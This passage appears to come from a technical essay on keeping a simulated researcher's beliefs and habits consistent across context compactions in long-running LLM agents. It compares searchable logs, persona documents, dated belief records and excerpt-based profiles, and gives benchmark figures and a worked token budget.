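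The system does well on tests of conversational memory. According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), it scored 64.1% on a 10-million-token benchmark, while the next system scored 40.6%. But if Dana's simulation chooses a grading method without treating the choice as a question that calls for a judgement, the system won't retrieve her objection.

Hindsight also has adjustable settings for scepticism, literalism and empathy. A higher scepticism setting might make the simulation doubt more claims, but wouldn't make it look for a counterexample before looking for support.

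A scaffold can avoid the retrieval problem by loading the whole record every time. *ID-RAG* tested this on a small scale in a simulated election between two candidates with handmade profiles of 16 or 17 items. One version of each candidate received the whole profile at every step, another looked up the relevant parts, and a third inferred its identity from general memories. With GPT-4o mini, looking up the relevant parts raised the candidates' scores on a quiz about themselves from 0.51 to 0.58 and from 0.52 to 0.60 by the last step. Loading the whole profile brought one candidate's actions closer still to her assigned character, but it made the simulation take 409 minutes, compared with 218 with lookup, apparently because the agents got stuck in repetitive conversations. With GPT-4o, the more capable model, the simulation ran fastest with the whole profile.

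The method includes a step for updating the profiles, but the experiment left it out. The profiles therefore never changed during these runs, and the results can't show whether a profile would stay accurate for a person who is still learning.

### A complete log that the agent can search

The value of a record of opinions depends on choosing well what to put in it, a choice that a complete log avoids. *Forget Freely, Grep Later* (Yang, Shi and Zhao, 2026) describes one such log, GrepMem. The agent continues from a summary as usual, while the scaffold copies every message and tool result into a plain text file. After the first compaction, the agent gets a tool that searches this file for a word or pattern and returns either the matching lines or a count of them.

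The team tested a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, with a context window of 32,768 tokens. They ran each memory method before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. In ContextBench, the agent reads up to 968,000 tokens of records in portions before seeing the questions.

| Correct answers | Summaries, untrained | GrepMem, untrained | Summaries, trained | GrepMem, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
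| ContextBench: exact values | 10.9% | 93.9% | 13.9% | 97.4% |
| ContextBench: finding and counting log entries | 6.6% | 75.0% | 6.6% | 95.3% |
| Three research questions in one session | 45.2% | 40.9% | 38.1% | 46.9% |
| Questions about a recorded agent run | 41.7% | 45.8% | 45.2% | 46.1% |

On ContextBench, the agents trained to use a log scored 95 to 97%, and no method that discards material got above 21%. The questions are ideal for a log because each requires finding an exact value or a count among thousands of similar lines, which a short summary couldn't hold. On the recorded runs, where many questions were about causes or changes of state, the trained agent scored less than one point higher than the agent with summaries. It searched about 19 times per run and used 2.3 times as many tokens.

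The research sessions are closer to Dana's work, but the log's 8.8-point lead there is uncertain. Before training, plain summaries did better than the log. Training then raised the log's score by six points, while the score with summaries fell by seven. The score with summaries had been 42.9% at the previous evaluation, so part of that fall is probably noise.

Salle and colleagues tried a similar idea with larger models. Before each compaction, their scaffold saved the full history to a file and included the file's location in the summary. This didn't clearly beat ordinary summaries on any of their three benchmarks. On PaperBench, it made little difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 but lowered GPT-5.3-Codex's score from 0.38 to about 0.24. The size of that drop is uncertain because they used three PaperBench papers and ran each twice per setting.

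The difference between the tasks probably explains most of the contrast. A ContextBench question names the item to look up, and the answer exists only in the history. An agent reproducing a paper has its code and the paper available, and it has no cue that a particular old remark is worth finding.

Training explains some of the rest. GrepMem found 94% of exact values without training, but training added 20 points when the agent had to find and count entries. In the research sessions, the log did worse than summaries before training and better afterward. Salle and colleagues didn't train their models to use the saved file.

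The agents may also have differed in how clearly they were told that they could search. GrepMem lists the search tool with the agent's other tools and reminds the agent after every compaction that it can search the full history. It also limits the output of each search to 6,000 characters, whereas an agent that opened a saved history of 160,000 tokens all at once could reach its compaction threshold again.

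The search tool can make a large difference. Yang and colleagues also tested an editable memory based on the earlier system MemGPT. The agent could edit a notepad of up to 4,000 characters that stayed in the system prompt, store longer passages elsewhere, and search its old messages. After training, the agent found 99.9% of the exact values but answered only 50% of the questions about log entries. Its search returned whole messages, five at a time, and counted messages instead of lines, which probably made those questions much harder. This design also used over three times as many tokens as GrepMem on ContextBench.

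A log would mainly protect Dana's decision about the grader, because an agent that needs a grading method has a reason to look it up. *Context as an Environment* (2026) explains that keyword search works only if the agent remembers roughly what the text said. Its system therefore has the model include a short headline in each response, giving the task, what it has verified and what it will do next. The headlines remain as an index after the full text leaves the context window. They could also record how the agent tested a claim, although the published format doesn't include this.

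### A profile with raw examples

A description of a habit doesn't show how the person applies it, so a scaffold could combine a short profile with excerpts from the person's own work. *Measuring What Persists* (2026) describes a similar design for Ada, a persistent agent. Ada's identity card lists eleven values and the ways each can go wrong, and the scaffold adds verbatim samples of Ada's earlier responses. Those samples are meant to show how Ada speaks, while excerpts from Dana's work would need to show how she thinks.

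Simulations of real people provide some evidence for keeping raw examples. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*, interviewed 293 homeowners about windows and doors, then simulated each one's reactions to advertisements and marketing claims. Adding the interview to the person's demographic facts helped a little, raising the accuracy of predicted ratings from 0.726 to 0.742 among people who had answered a fixed list of questions. Adding the person's actual response to one similar advertisement improved the predicted ratings further.

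The researchers also had a model judge how closely each simulation's explanation matched the person's. Simulations that reasoned more like the person predicted his or her ratings better, and accuracy was more strongly correlated with this similarity than with whether the interview contained the relevant information. This is only a correlation, and reactions to window advertisements are very different from research decisions. Still, it suggests choosing excerpts that show Dana working on a similar problem over ones that merely state her views. A record of how she once critiqued a claim about another training method would be more useful than a paragraph in which she calls herself sceptical.

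Excerpts take up far more space than descriptions, and someone has to choose them. A model can also copy a surface detail from an excerpt, such as a particular objection, when working on a problem where Dana wouldn't raise it.

### How the designs compare

The table applies these results to Dana. The entries are inferences, since nobody has tested any of the designs on a case like hers.

| Design | New belief (10%) | Priority | Habit | Decision about the grader | Likeliest failure |
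|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona document, reloaded unchanged | No, restores 30% | Yes, if her writings show it | Partly | No | It overrides newer views |
| Her own prose, word for word | Yes, if she wrote it openly | Partly | Yes, through examples | Yes, if she wrote it openly | It outgrows the window |
| Separate record of opinions | Yes | Yes | Only as a description | Yes | Entries are wrong or missing |
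| Complete searchable log | If the agent searches | Unlikely | Unlikely | Probably | The agent has no reason to search |
| Profile with raw examples | Only with updates | Yes | Yes, through examples | Only with updates | The examples don't fit the new problem |

No single design covers all four kinds of detail, but the designs miss different ones, so a combination could cover most of them. The persona document records what was true of Dana on day one, a separate record tracks what has changed, raw examples preserve the habit, and the log lets someone check the rest.

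### Room to change her mind

The main objection to protecting a record is that it preserves the person as somebody first described her. Real researchers change their minds, and two weeks of experiments ought to change Dana's. A scaffold that keeps reloading her old opinions would undo what she has learned, as when the Kiriluk simulation kept planning to finish an article that had already come out.

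Letting the agent rewrite its own description solves that problem but allows drift. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes a scaffold that separates a fixed persona file from a growing memory file, on the grounds that mixing the two makes an agent's behaviour shift unpredictably as its memory grows. *L3M* (2026) describes a compromise in which an agent may edit its own copy of a persona, but only a human can change the shared original.

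Dated entries work better for views that form during the run. Each entry records the old view, the new view and the reason for the change, while the persona document stays the same. *Emergi-PersonaOS* (2026) similarly requires the system to keep evidence of the events that justified any lasting change to a character. An auditor can then tell whether a belief changed after a relevant event, such as two failed experiments, or without one.

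A memory entry that includes the reason for a decision also shows when the decision no longer holds. If somebody gives Dana a grader trained on separate data, her objection about shared training data no longer applies, and she should probably reconsider. An entry that only forbids the second model might keep her from doing so.

Dated entries are longer, and the agent has to stop to write them. They also keep the old view in front of the model, which might use the wrong number. *Seeing, Maintaining, and Learning* (2026), a survey of agent memory, states that systems that model individuals must update preferences without letting obsolete ones persist. A written reason may not be the real one, since models can produce a plausible justification for almost any change, so an entry should point to the evidence in the log. A very prominent 10% could make the simulation too slow to update when the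 evidence changes, and none of these papers measures that.

### Dana's memory in 200,000 tokens

Suppose Dana's simulation has a window of 200,000 tokens. This is one way to divide it:

| Part | Tokens | What happens at a compaction |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt and tool descriptions | 10,000 | The scaffold sends them again unchanged |
| Persona document: the core of Dana's writings | 20,000 | The scaffold sends it again unchanged |
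| About 20 excerpts of Dana at work | 12,000 | The scaffold sends them again word for word |
| Record of beliefs, priorities and decisions | 4,000 | A program copies it and merges in new entries |
| Working summary of the task | 4,000 | The model writes a new one |
| Latest turns | 20,000 | They stay as they are |
| Room for new work | 110,000 | It moves to the log and leaves the window |
| Reserve for writing the summary and entries | 20,000 | It becomes free again |

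The persona document, excerpts and record take up 36,000 tokens, or 18% of the window. Without them, the agent could do 146,000 tokens of new work between compactions instead of 110,000. Over a run of 3.3 million tokens, keeping them raises the number of compactions from about 23 to 30, and each extra compaction is another chance to lose something from the working summary.

Most of the excerpts should come from the real Dana, not from the run. If the simulation had already begun to drift, excerpts of its recent work would make it drift further.

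At the start, the record contains her view from the old essay:

> **Carry-over.** 30% that the honesty effect carries over in general. Source: essay in the persona document.

On day five, after two experiments have failed, the simulation writes a replacement:

> As of day 5, the estimated probability that the honesty effect carries over in general is 10%. The earlier estimate, from the essay, was 30%. It was lowered because two early experiments failed (log entries 212 and 240).

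The agent adds this to the end of its history and leaves the old entry in place for now. Models reuse stored calculations for unchanged text, but an edit near the top of the window means everything after it must be processed again. In a test reported in *Contexture* (2026), removing 2,000 tokens from the middle of a stored context meant reprocessing 41,000 tokens instead of 1,500. Compaction requires most of that reprocessing anyway, so cleaning up the record then adds the least computation.

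The first compaction to follow comes when the window reaches 180,000 tokens. The scaffold starts by copying the whole history into the log, including any reasoning that the provider returns. If that fails, it should stop, as the system in *AgentEvolver* (2026) does, because a summary with no original behind it can't be checked. Next, while the full history and the persona are still in the window, the scaffold asks the simulation what it has concluded, ruled out or come to care about more since the last compaction, and why. Its answer supplies an entry for the grader:

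> **Grader.** On day 6, I decided not to use a second model. I had been considering it, but it learned from much the same data and would probably miss the same lies (log entry 301).

The model then writes the working summary, and a program merges the new entries into the record without rewording them. The next request starts at about 70,000 tokens. The essay in the persona document still gives 30%, but the record, which comes later in the window, gives 10% and marks the essay's figure as out of date. Because the program copies the number, the number can't drift towards the typical 50% as a repeatedly paraphrased belief might.

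The second compaction to follow is in the third week. By now the working summary no longer mentions the two failed experiments, because they don't affect the next step. The simulation has needed a grading method, found the entry about the grader, and graded the fourth setting by hand. The effect appeared there too, so the simulation has raised its estimate:

> **Carry-over.** The estimated probability that the honesty effect carries over in general was 20% on day 17, up from 10% on day 5, because the effect appeared in the fourth setting, which was graded by hand (log entry 1904). Earlier versions of this estimate are in log entry 243.

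The 30% is no longer in the record and remains only in the essay and the log. Keeping every past version in the window would eventually fill the record with history. In 4,000 tokens, the record can hold about 65 entries of roughly 60 tokens each, or about 160 shorter entries without dates or reasons. This design would still leave out most of what distinguishes the real Dana.

Whether the simulation keeps her habit of looking for counterexamples depends on the excerpts, the latest turns and the papers in the persona document. If it loses the habit, no entry in the record will reliably restore it.

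Exact copying also preserves mistakes. If the simulation had recorded at the first compaction that it was *planning* to use the second model, the program would have copied that error through every later compaction. A person or a separate model would have to compare a sample of entries with the log now and then. This would take a few thousand tokens per entry, which is small for a run of this length, but it would not detect missing entries.
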